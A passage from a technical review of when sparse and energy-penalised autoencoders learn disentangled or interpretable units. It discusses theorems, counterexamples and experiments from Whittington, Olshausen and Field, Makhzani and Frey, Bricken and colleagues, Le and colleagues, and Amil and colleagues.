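For two factors spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the aligned code has the units e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1. A rotated code might have the units 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4. Both codes have a total variance of ⅔, but the squared biases add 2 to the energy of the aligned code and 3.92 to that of the rotated one.

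A further theorem covers a setting closer to an autoencoder. The network receives only a mixture of the factors, x = De, and must rebuild it exactly from z with a linear decoder. The squared decoder weights must add up to a fixed number K, which stops the network from shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder weights to compensate. If the columns of D are perpendicular and equally long, every code with minimal energy is disentangled and represents all the factors.

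In an image, this would mean that each factor adds one fixed picture at varying strength. The brightness of a lamp roughly fits this, but the position of an object does not, because adding more or less of a fixed picture cannot move the object.

### The error in the theorem for mixed data

The published version of this theorem was wrong because it did not require the code to be linear in the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and Whittington and colleagues added the assumption in a corrigendum, with a counterexample showing why it is needed.

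The counterexample has two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, uniform between −1 and 1, with four units and K = 4. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One pair of ReLU units represents u, with activations max(0, u) and max(0, −u), and the other pair represents v in the same way, so all four units depend on both factors. For example, when e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0, u and v are both about 0.71, and the activations in each pair are 0.71 and 0. The decoder recovers u and v by subtracting the second activation in each pair from the first, and then rebuilds the input exactly.

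At most one unit in a pair is active at a time, so the squared activations add up to u² + v², which equals e₁² + e₂². The average of this sum, the code's energy, is ⅔, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same K. The corrigendum also proves that no nonnegative code with this K has an energy below ⅔.

The paired code has a lower loss because it needs no biases. Adding the same amount to both units of a pair would not change the decoder's output, which lets the ReLUs keep one of the two at zero. The original proof had left out changes like this, which do not affect the output.

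A paired code for e₁ and e₂ themselves is disentangled and also has energy ⅔. The counterexample therefore does not show that low energy favours mixed units, only that mixed and disentangled codes can have the same energy. The table compares four codes for these factors, all with K = 4.

| Code | Energy | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with biases, aligned | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Linear with biases, rotated by 45 degrees | 2.33 | 2.00 |
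| ReLU pairs, aligned | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| ReLU pairs, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Among linear codes, both penalties are lowest for the aligned one. Among ReLU pairs, the aligned and rotated codes have equal energy, but L1 is lower for the rotated code, as it was for uniform factors in the previous section.

Paired units resemble the ON and OFF cells of the retina, which respond to increases and decreases in light. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) show that splitting a variable into such a pair is optimal for dense codes but not for sparse ones.

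### What the simulations add

For codes that are not linear in the factors, the support for disentanglement is empirical. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with penalties on energy and squared weights, and kept activations nonnegative with either a ReLU or a further penalty. For each unit, they measured the information it carried about each factor and divided the largest amount by the total. They then averaged these shares over the active units and rescaled the result so that a perfectly disentangled code scores 1 and a code whose units carry equal information about every factor scores 0.

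One autoencoder received 50 numbers, each a linear mixture of six factors. Another, with three hidden layers on each side of its latent layer, received 50 numbers that a small random network had computed from six factors. Both learned disentangled codes only with all the constraints.

They also trained networks with five hidden layers to predict mixtures of the factors. All the layers became disentangled when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only the later layers did when the inputs were cubed. Training separated the factors even though each layer had at least 180 units, more than enough for mixed ReLU pairs. The autoencoders are a weaker test of whether training separates factors when mixed pairs would also fit, because they had only 10 latent units and pairs for all six factors would take 12.

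The image experiments used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each image as a probability distribution over codes and penalise that distribution's distance from a standard normal distribution. The images came from Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes with six known factors. The researchers applied a ReLU to the mean of each latent unit and penalised some of the decoder's weights. They added no energy penalty because the VAE's own penalty already limits activity.

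The mutual information gap measures how much the information about each factor is concentrated in a single unit. In these models, it rose with the strength of the weight penalty and was generally higher than in β-VAEs, a standard method that strengthens the VAE's own penalty. Reconstruction stayed accurate. Adding a ReLU to a β-VAE also raised its score. Models trained on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes with five factors, gave similar results.

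These experiments show that nonnegative units can follow single factors in images, at least in small VAEs trained on artificial scenes. None of the image models had an L1 penalty, so we can't conclude from them that L1 would have the same effect.

### Whether L1 fails because factors are always present

Whittington and colleagues found that an L1 penalty did not disentangle the factors in their linear mixtures at any strength they tested. They explain that all codes with the same L1 penalty lie on a diamond whose corners are on the units' axes. Two uniform factors fill a square, which fits best inside the diamond when turned by 45 degrees, and that turn mixes the factors as much as possible. They conclude that ReLUs help because they keep activations nonnegative, not because they make them sparse.

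However, their factors were uniform between 0 and 1, so every factor was present in every example. L1 suits factors that are usually absent. To see whether this explains the failure, suppose instead that two factors are each present with probability p, independently, and that each is uniform between −1 and 1 when present. With two signed units and no biases, the average L1 penalty is p for the code aligned with the factors and √2(p − p²/3) for the code rotated by 45 degrees.

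| Probability that a factor is present | L1, aligned | L1, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The aligned code has the lower penalty when p is below about 0.88, and no angle between the two codes gives a lower penalty than both. Changing how often the factors are present can therefore reverse the result. At p = 1, a slight rotation away from the aligned code lowers the penalty, but at any p below 1 it raises the penalty, so even rare absences affect training that moves in small steps.

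*Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (Wu, 2015) studies the same question for dictionaries with as many vectors as the data have dimensions. It gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum of the L1 penalty. The condition covers factors that are mostly absent and factors that are mostly present. If no two dictionary vectors have an absolute cosine similarity above μ, the true dictionary can be a local minimum even when the average number of factors present at once is as large as a constant times 1/μ². Vectors that are closer to perpendicular therefore allow more factors at once. But a local minimum is not always the best code, as the row for p = 0.9 shows.

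The aligned code also has the lower L1 when the factors are often near zero but almost never exactly zero. Factors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, are an example. For two such factors, each with an average absolute value of 1, L1 is 2 for the aligned code and 2.12 for the rotated one.

An experiment by Whittington and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained an autoencoder on six categories, only one of which was present in each example. In this case L1 did produce units that each responded to a single category, and so did their combination of nonnegative activations, low energy and small weights.

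They also prove a theorem for the case where exactly one category is present in each image. Suppose the categories are equally common and the pictures they add, treated as vectors, are perpendicular and equally long. Then in every nonnegative code with minimal energy and a fixed amount of decoder weight, each unit responds to at most one category. The counterexample with ReLU pairs does not apply because, with one category per image, any code is a list of activations for each category, which is linear in the category indicators even if the encoder is nonlinear. The theorem requires all examples of a category to be identical, which is not true of photographs of dogs.

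### When sparsity makes the dictionary unique

Results on sparse dictionaries do not require factors to be independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each input is a weighted sum of at most k vectors from a dictionary of m. They ask when any dictionary that reconstructs the data from at most k vectors per input must match the original, except for the order and scale of its vectors.

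Suppose that k is 1, that each image contains one of m patterns, and that another dictionary also rebuilds every image from a single vector. Each pattern must then be a multiple of one vector in the other dictionary. Two patterns cannot be multiples of the same vector, because they would then be multiples of each other and indistinguishable in any code. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

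For larger k, the proof requires that no two different codes with at most k active units produce the same input. This can hold even when the dictionary has more vectors than the input has dimensions. The proof also requires k to be smaller than m, which excludes the case where every factor is always present. With two factors and two units, for example, every rotated code also has at most two active units, so limiting the number of active units to two does not rule out any rotation.

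The theorems also require enough varied data. Drawing k + 1 random inputs for each possible set of k vectors is enough with probability one. With 10 vectors and k = 2, there are 45 sets, so 135 inputs suffice. With 1,000 vectors and k = 10, the number rises to about 3 × 10²⁴ inputs. Hillar and Sommer note that in computer experiments with moderate compression, far less data than their bounds suggest seems to be enough.

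A Top-k rule enforces the theorem's limit on active units if k is no larger than that limit, while an L1 penalty only encourages the network to meet it. In both cases, the guarantee covers only networks that reconstruct the data exactly. The theorem does not establish that training will reach such a solution, and a one-layer encoder may be unable to compute the right code.

### Recovering features known in advance

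Researchers can test whether training reaches the right solution by using data made from a known dictionary. Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and made each input by combining a few of them with random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder had one layer of ReLU units, an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of fixed length. Conjecture measured recovery by finding the decoder vector most similar to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities.

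When the autoencoder had as many units as there were features, it recovered the features best at sparsity penalty strengths between about 0.03 and 0.3. Networks with up to eight times as many units as features still recovered nearly all of them. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs well but recovered the features poorly. This is direct evidence that a sparsity penalty can help recover features when minimizing reconstruction error alone does not, at least when the data are sparse and linear.

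Conjecture cites Whittington and colleagues in support and says their constraints include sparsity, but that study found that L1 failed on its continuous factors. The two results are compatible because Conjecture's features were usually absent. Conjecture did not vary the number of active features while keeping everything else fixed, so its test, unlike the calculation above, does not isolate the effect of frequency.

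Autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs also recovered the features without an L1 penalty, although the right amount of noise was harder to find than the right penalty strength. This fits the analysis by Arpit and colleagues, who show that training on noisy inputs acts approximately like a penalty that can make units sparse. Their theorems are about how often a unit is active and do not prove that it follows one factor.

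The method gave less clear results on activations from a small language model. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, and one of the researchers later wrote that these autoencoders were probably undertrained.

More recent theorems deal with sparse autoencoders themselves. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the limit where features become so rare that almost every input with any feature has only one. It proves that the unique best solution then recovers every feature, if the network has enough units and no two feature vectors have a positive dot product. When features are less rare, some can shrink or vanish from the code.

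*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reaches a weaker conclusion. Under its assumptions about the data, each true feature is close to a weighted sum of vectors from any other valid dictionary, and no vector contributes to two features. A feature may therefore be split across several units, but each of those units would still have one meaning.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct the data with small error and meet the theorem's other conditions. One condition is that the activations minimise the squared error for whichever units are active. An ordinary L1 autoencoder breaks this condition because it shrinks its activations, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

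### Factors that never reach their extremes together

Real factors are rarely independent. In photographs, boats mostly appear with water and bright skies with daylight. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that the theorem for linear, nonnegative codes does not need independence. Whether each unit follows one factor depends mainly on which extreme values of the factors can occur together.

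Suppose a network receives the horizontal and vertical positions of a dot, s₁ and s₂, as two numbers. If the dot appears equally often at the four corners (±1, ±1), a mixed unit s₁ + s₂ needs a bias of 2 to stay nonnegative. Its squared bias is 4, compared with a total of 2 for two units that each follow one position. If the dot appears equally often at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the two positions are never both −1, so the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1. Its squared bias is 1, which is less than the total of 2 for the separate units. The positions are uncorrelated in both cases, but only the four corners give a disentangled code.

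Separate units can also be optimal when the factors are correlated. Suppose the dot is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) 80% of the time and at one of the other two corners the rest of the time. Its two coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, but separate units remain optimal because all four corners occur.

For two factors with mean zero, each oriented so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the exact condition is that

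(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂E[s₁s₂] > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every mixture with nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. If any mixture violates it, the optimal code contains mixed units. In one of their experiments, removing a single data point was enough to change the optimal code from separate to mixed.

Such sensitivity depends on exact reconstruction. In another test, the data were the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 0.01. The network learned a disentangled code when training put enough emphasis on reconstruction. With less emphasis, it reconstructed the rare corner less accurately and mixed the factors. A combination that appears in few photographs may therefore have no effect on the units.

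Dorrell and colleagues extend to other activity penalties the result for factors whose extreme values occur in every combination. For L1, the argument shows only that separate units tie with a mixed unit, because splitting the unit s₁ + s₂ + 2 into s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 leaves the total activity unchanged. The limit on decoder weights can break this tie, as it does for the two linear codes in the earlier table.

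They also tested the idea on Isaac3D, a set of realistic rendered scenes, using an autoencoder with heavily penalised weights and latent units restricted to certain values. Removing extreme combinations of factors from the training images made the units mix factors more than removing ordinary combinations or adding correlations that left the extremes in place. This autoencoder lacked an L1 penalty and the theorem's nonnegative units, so the result supports the general pattern but does not test the theorem itself.

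### Why nonlinear images remain a problem

All these theorems assume a linear decoder, and most also assume that factors or features combine linearly in the data. Without such assumptions, independence is not enough to identify the factors, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved for nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999.

Variables can be independent without each following one factor. For example, two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, can be converted to standard normal variables, rotated as a pair by 45 degrees, and converted back to uniform variables. Factor values of 0.84 and 0.50 become 1.0 and 0 on the normal scale, then 0.71 and 0.71 after the rotation, and finally 0.76 and 0.76. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both factors. A sufficiently flexible decoder can undo these steps and produce the same images.

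The activations have the same joint distribution in both codes, so activity penalties are equal on average. This applies to the L1 penalty, the energy and the orthonormal penalty.

Rare factors have the same problem if the decoder is flexible enough. Suppose that, in images with only one factor present, unit 1 responds to factor 1 when it is weak and factor 2 when it is strong, while unit 2 responds to factor 1 when it is strong and factor 2 when it is weak. If both factors are equally common and have the same range of strengths, these polysemantic units are active exactly as often and as strongly as units that each follow one factor, so their activity is just as sparse. A deep decoder could rebuild the images from this code, but a linear decoder could not, which is why the dictionary theorems can exclude this code.

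Some other constraint must therefore favour the disentangled code, such as a simple encoder and decoder or a penalty on their weights. That may be why the weight penalty mattered so much in the VAEs trained on Shapes3D.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that learning disentangled codes without labels is impossible in general unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, the methods enforced the properties that their losses encouraged, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so even with labelled factors,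 whether a code counts as disentangled can depend on the measure.

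## Experiments on natural images

Photographs come without a list of true factors, so researchers who train models on them cannot check a unit against a known answer. Most have displayed each unit's weights as a small picture and judged by eye what it resembled. Since 1996, sparse models trained on natural images have repeatedly produced units whose weights look like edges.

### Edges from ten photographs

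Simple cells, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and width. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness could account for this. Their model writes an image patch I as a sum of small pictures φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and minimises

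Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels and σ is a scaling constant. With S(x) = |x|, the second term is the L1 penalty. They also tried log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and all three gave similar results.

The experiments used patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The photographs were filtered first because coarse variations in brightness would otherwise have dominated the error. The algorithm learned 192 pictures from about 400,000 patches. To rule out rescaling, it adjusted the length of each picture so that every coefficient kept the same variance.

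Nearly all the pictures became short edges or bars, each covering a small part of the patch at one angle and one scale. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. A few coarse pictures spread over the whole patch instead.

Principal components, which span the same space as the units of a dense linear autoencoder, look quite different. The ones Olshausen and Field computed for patches of natural scenes extended over the whole patch. Images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but with all edges scrambled give components that look identical, so the components don't show that the originals had edges. This is a useful but limited control, because principal components are only one of the many sets of units that reconstruct equally well.

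A second control used artificial images made from a few active pixels, a few gratings, or a few Gabor functions (gratings that fade with distance from a centre). In each case the algorithm recovered the elements used to make the images, so the edges it learned from photographs were not built into the method.

Sparse activity alone was weak evidence of learning. Kurtosis, which measures how strongly values cluster near zero with occasional extremes, was 20 after training but already 7 with random pictures, because the search for coefficients makes activity sparse whatever the pictures are.

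### Fewer active units, larger parts

A stronger sparsity constraint makes each unit represent more of an image, because fewer units share the reconstruction. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders with 1,000 units on handwritten digits and varied k, the number of units their Top-k rule keeps. The units learned very local features when k was 100 and longer strokes when k was 40. When k was 10, the features covered so much of the digit that they no longer divided it into parts.

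A simple classifier that took the units' activations as input did best in the middle of this range, with an error of 1.35% for k = 25, compared with 1.54% for k = 40 and 2.10% for k = 10. On photographs of toys, with 4,000 units, the best of three values of k was 150. So no single amount of sparsity is right, and the experimenter partly chooses the size of the "part" that a unit stands for. The classifier also worked best when it received more activations than the autoencoder had used in training. For digits, it received the 75 largest activations from a network trained with k = 25.

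Makhzani and Frey also trained 1,000 units on a million patches of 8 × 8 pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. With k set to 50, the units became localised Gabor filters, which respond to edges. Edge-detecting units therefore appear when an activation rule imposes sparsity, as well as when a penalty does.

One question is whether a single pass through an encoder can pick the right units. Suppose that an image is an exact sum of k dictionary vectors of length 1, that no two vectors in the dictionary have a dot product above μ in absolute value, and that the coefficients run from z₁, the largest, down to zₖ, the smallest. Makhzani and Frey prove that the k largest sums in the encoder then belong to the right units if

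kμ ≤ zₖ/(2z₁).

With ten equally strong units, the guarantee requires μ to be at most 0.05. It does not cover the paper's own experiment on photographs, because with k = 50, μ would have to be 0.01 or less, and any 1,000 vectors in the 192 dimensions of a small colour patch must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.065. The encoder may still select the right units, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, when dictionary vectors overlap, a unit can receive a large sum from an image that other units represent better.

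### Similar filters, different selectivity

Sparse coding avoids this problem by letting units compete. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, measured how much that competition matters for single units. They trained three models on one million natural image patches, each with 256 pixels as input and 768 units:

- a linear autoencoder
- a sparse autoencoder with sigmoid units, the type in Ng's lecture notes
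- a sparse coding network with lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress others with similar weights.

All three networks learned oriented, Gabor-like filters. When shown striped patterns at many angles, units in the sparse coding network responded to a narrower range of angles than units in the other two.

This comparison has no dense control. The linear model is the version of independent component analysis by Le, Karpenko and colleagues, whose loss adds a smoothed L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. The sigmoid model's usual penalty is on average activity. All three models in the study are therefore sparse, so the edges that the "linear autoencoder" learned don't show what reconstruction alone would produce.

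What it does isolate is the effect of how a unit computes its activation. In the sparse coding network, the activations settle at values that satisfy

aₖ = max(0, bₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ − λ),

where bₖ is the dot product of the image with unit k's weights, Gₖₙ is the dot product of the weights of units k and n, and the sum runs over all the other units. The activation of each unit thus depends on what the others have already accounted for.

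Suppose unit 1 has weights (1, 0), unit 2 has weights (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 0.1. The table compares unit 1 in this network with a ReLU unit that has the same weights and a bias of −0.1.

| Input | ReLU unit | Unit 1 with inhibition | Unit 2 with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| (1.71, 1) | 1.61 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

The second input adds a pattern perpendicular to unit 1's weights. The ReLU unit's response stays the same, however large the addition is. With inhibition, unit 1's response falls to 0.19 because unit 2 matches the new input better, and returning it to 0.90 requires making unit 1's own pattern much stronger in the input.

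Paiton and colleagues call the set of inputs that give a unit the same activation its iso-response surface. For a linear, sigmoid or ReLU unit in a single layer, this surface is flat and perpendicular to the weights. With inhibition, it curves away from the origin, as the step from 1 to 1.71 in the table shows. In this example the surface curves on one side only. At the input (1, −1), unit 2 is inactive and unit 1 has an activation of 0.90. In a larger dictionary, a unit has competitors in more directions. Paiton and colleagues tested 100 units on 600 two-dimensional slices each, and found that the surface curved away from the origin in nearly all the slices that pointed towards another unit's weights. The curvature increased with the number of units.

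Their best-controlled experiment gave a linear network the same weights as the sparse coding network. For each unit, they counted how many of 100,000 natural patches produced at least half of its maximum activation. Units in the sparse coding network, which inhibit each other, reached this threshold for fewer patches, and those patches looked more like the units' weights. Since both networks had the same weights, the difference in selectivity came entirely from the inhibition.

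Naming units by looking at their weights can be misleading. Two units' weights can show the same edge even though one of the units also responds to high-contrast patches without that edge. In a one-layer autoencoder with ReLU units, each unit's surfaces of equal activation are flat, so its filter tends to look more specific than its responses are. A Top-k rule sets a unit to zero once k others exceed it, but until then the unit's activation doesn't depend on them. An encoder with several layers can have curved surfaces, but training it to reduce reconstruction error doesn't guarantee them.

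### Noise in place of a penalty

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) obtained sparsity without the L1 penalty or the Top-k rule, both of which impose it directly. They added random noise to each CIFAR-10 image and trained an autoencoder with one layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct the clean version. The loss contained only the reconstruction error.

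Noise in the pixels favours inactive units because the ReLU outputs zero for negative sums. If a unit's encoder weights have length ‖w‖ and the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, the noise in the unit's sum has standard deviation ‖w‖σ. The unit passes all of this noise to the decoder when its sum is far above zero, and none when its sum is far below. If the sum would be exactly zero without noise, the noise still adds error, raising the average activation from 0 to about 0.4‖w‖σ, because the ReLU removes negative values and keeps positive ones. Error is therefore lowest when a unit's sum is well below zero for most images and well above zero for the few where the unit is useful.

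Noise also discourages duplicate units. Two active units with similar encoder weights receive nearly the same noise, so their errors add up in the output. The errors partly average out when the units take input from different parts of the image, because their noise is then independent.

The trained networks matched this analysis. As the noise increased, the biases became more negative and fewer units were active for each image. At noise levels of σ = 0.1 and above, some units developed Gabor filters and others centre-surround filters, which respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings. These filters were clearest for σ between 0.3 and 1.5. Without noise, the network did not become sparse and its weights looked random.

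The noise-free network is a dense control, which the study of the three sparse models lacks. It had the same data, architecture and loss, but learned no edges. However, the comparison relies on visual judgement. Bricken and colleagues looked for a number that would capture the difference, but the random-looking weights scored better on standard measures such as the cosine similarity between units. Noise also reduces the quality of the reconstructions, which were blurry at σ = 0.8.

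The same study trained networks on CIFAR-10 pixels with an L1 penalty. When the weights had a fixed length, the stronger penalties produced Gabor filters and textures but no centre-surround filters. A network that could rescale its weights still became sparse, but it did not learn Gabor filters or other interpretable units.

Top-k did worse in this setting. Some units had such large, uniform weights that they were always among the k most active. Others had memorised individual training images, so that a particular car, plane, dog or frog was visible in their weights. Makhzani and Frey had found edges with the same kind of rule, but they used small patches with the correlations between neighbouring pixels removed. These networks were trained on whole, unprocessed images. A unit that has memorised a photograph of a frog is easy to name and may be highly selective, but it does not detect frogs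 in general.

Noise initially produced fewer dead units than L1. In the one-layer networks, it made activity sparse without killing any units, whereas L1 killed most of them. But with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, many units died if training continued after the loss had stopped improving. In one run, which used the activations of an image model instead of pixels, about 92% of the units eventually died. These deaths did not affect the loss, and larger batches or a simpler training algorithm prevented them. Across a range of strengths of noise, L1 and Top-k, sparser networks generally had more dead units. The number of dead units therefore depends on the training algorithm and the level of sparsity, as well as on the method used to make the network sparse.

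### A face unit chosen with labels

All the units described so far come from networks with one layer, and many of them received only small patches as input. The 2012 network of Le and colleagues had the best chance of learning whole objects. It took colour images of 200 × 200 pixels, had a billion adjustable weights, and was trained for three days on 1,000 machines.

The network has three stages with three layers each. The first layer of a stage applies filters to small regions (18 × 18 pixels in the first stage) and, unlike a convolutional layer, learns separate filters for each location. The second layer pools neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squared outputs. The third evens out differences in local contrast. Each stage learns to reconstruct its own input, which is pixels for the first stage and the activity of the stage below for the later ones.

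The sparsity penalty applies to the pooled outputs:

λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(Wᵀx)²),

where W holds the encoder weights, the square applies to each filter's output, Hⱼ sums the squares in pool j, and ε is a small constant. Ignoring ε, two filters that are both active at strength 1 cost 2 if they are in different pools but only 1.41 if they share one. This favours pools of filters that are often active together. The pooled unit then responds to any of several related patterns, which makes it less sensitive to small changes such as a shift in position.

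The researchers used labels only after training, to pick out the face unit by its responses to the 37,000 test images. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the most accurate one, then reported the best unit. They repeated this for human bodies and cat faces. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
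|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best unit, ordinary autoencoder with 3 layers | 72.3 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

Choosing both the unit and the threshold on the test images inflates the score slightly. With so many images, even the best of 100,000 units unrelated to faces would score within about a tenth of a percentage point of 64.8%. Among units that do respond to faces, selecting the highest scorer would inflate the score by less than one point. Computing the final score on a separate set of labelled images would have removed this bias.

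A more serious problem is that selection also finds units that separate the two groups of images for other reasons. The faces came from one collection of photographs and the other images from ImageNet, so a unit that responded to centred portraits, or to the typical background of a news photograph, could have scored well without responding to faces as such. An image patch scored 74%, which suggests that the face test was relatively easy. The body test is more convincing in this respect, because its positive and negative examples came from the same collection. In that test, the best unit beat the best patch by 8.6 points.

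The researchers also tested the face unit on ten faces that they shifted and enlarged, and on ten others that were turned away from the camera. The response persisted under these changes, which a fixed template could not easily achieve. But each test used only ten faces, and the tests only varied images that contained a face.

Labels can show that a network contains a selective unit, but not that its typical unit is selective, because the method reports only the best unit for each concept. They also cannot reveal units for concepts that nobody thought to test. Le and colleagues' network learned to detect faces without labels, but the researchers needed labels to know which unit to look at.

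The experiment provides little evidence about the role of sparsity, because Le and colleagues did not report results for the same network without the sparsity penalty. The ordinary autoencoders in their comparison scored nine to eleven points lower on faces, but they used sigmoid units and differed in other ways. Removing only the contrast layers lowered the face score from 81.7% to 78.5%, so sparsity does not explain the whole gap.

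### Why edges are easier than objects

Autoencoders have learned edge-like filters with several different penalties, with an activation rule and with noise, from photographs of forests as well as of cars and frogs. This is good evidence that this kind of filter reflects the structure of natural images rather than the quirks of one method. But it is not evidence that an individual unit would reappear in a second training run.

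Edges also suit these models unusually well. A linear decoder builds an image by adding fixed pictures, and a short edge at a given place is close to such a picture, whereas a dog's appearance changes when it sits, turns or stands farther away. The strokes that Makhzani and Frey found are an intermediate case, because handwritten digits are centred and similar in size, which makes the same stroke recur in almost the same place.

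An edge unit also carries little information about objects. The same short edge may belong to a cheek, a shadow or a branch, and only the other edges around it distinguish them. In Le and colleagues' network, the best first-layer unit scored 7.7 to 10.7 points lower than the best unit in the full network on each of the three concepts. Depth and pooling therefore seem to matter for object units at least as much as a penalty does. The only direct evidence for such units in these experiments is one face unit, one body unit and one cat unit, all from a single network.

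## A direct comparison of sparse and dense autoencoders

Few of the experiments on photographs included a dense autoencoder as a control. Amil and colleagues compared sparse and dense autoencoders directly, using views of virtual rooms with known camera positions.

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells. These neurons become active when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the neuron's place field. Amil and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder that learns only to reproduce views, and never receives a position, would develop similar units.

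### Two networks that differ in the penalty

Amil and colleagues collected images from four arenas in Animal-AI, a virtual testing ground for artificial agents: a maze with high walls (Double T-maze), an arena with an opaque cylinder (Cylinder), one with a wall that can hide a reward (Object Permanence) and one with a semi-transparent box (Thorndike). In each arena they took 10,000 colour images from random positions, excluding the strips nearest the walls, and in random directions. They presented the images in random order so the networks could not learn from the sequence of views along a path.

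Each image is 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. Three convolutional layers reduce it to 6,400 numbers, and a further layer reduces these to the 1,000 ReLU units of the latent layer. The decoder reverses these steps. Each arena had its own network, trained in batches of 256 images.

The sparse autoencoders used the orthonormal activity penalty with λ = 1,000, and the dense ones used λ = 0. Training stopped when the reconstruction loss reached 0.0005. If that loss is an average over pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical error is about 2% of the brightness range. Because both networks stopped at the same error, differences between their units can't be explained by one network reconstructing the images better.

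Amil and colleagues report that the orthonormal penalty gives fewer dead units and better, more reliable results than L1, but they give no figures for either. Their experiment therefore compares the orthonormal penalty only with no penalty, and doesn't show what L1 would do in the same arenas.

### How strongly the penalty acts in these settings

In these settings, the norm in the penalty is 31.6 if every unit is silent and, as derived earlier, at least 27.3 otherwise. The loss multiplies this norm by λ/(mn), which is 1/256 here, so going from silence to the minimum lowers the loss by about 0.017. That is 34 times the reconstruction error at which training stopped, so the penalty is strong enough to reshape the code.

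It is much weaker on how many units each image activates. Suppose each image activates a random set of units, all at the same strength, and that strength is chosen to minimize the expected squared norm. The table gives the square root of that minimum.

| Active units per image | Norm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 |
| 100 | 30.5 |
| All 1,000 | 31.6 |

One active unit per image is best, but ten are almost as good, because two random sets of ten out of 1,000 rarely overlap. Using ten instead of one adds only about 0.0002 to the loss, less than half of the final reconstruction error. The autoencoder could therefore use several units per image with little added loss if that improved the reconstruction. Amil and colleagues do not state how many units were active per image.

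The penalty also does not determine which images share a unit. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a related identity to link two families of methods for learning from unlabelled images. One family penalises similarity between the codes of different images, and the other penalises correlation between units. Both usually add a term that pulls together the codes of two altered versions of the same image, which teaches the network to ignore the alterations. The autoencoders of Amil and colleagues have no such term, so only the encoder and the reconstruction error lead similar views to share a unit.

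If each image activated exactly one unit and the images were divided equally among the units, each unit would be active for 10 of the 10,000 images. This calculated ideal case helps show what the measures below can detect.

### Rate maps and place fields

Amil and colleagues made a rate map of each unit to show where in the arena it was active. They divided the arena's floor into 60 × 60 bins and averaged the unit's activity over the images taken in each bin. They then blurred the map with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was three bins, and divided it by its maximum.

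To count place fields, the researchers marked every bin with at least 20% of the maximum activity and grouped adjacent marked bins. A group counted as a place field if it covered between 3% and 50% of the map (108 to 1,800 bins).

Most units in the sparse autoencoders had one or two place fields. Many units in the dense autoencoders were active almost everywhere and had no definite field.

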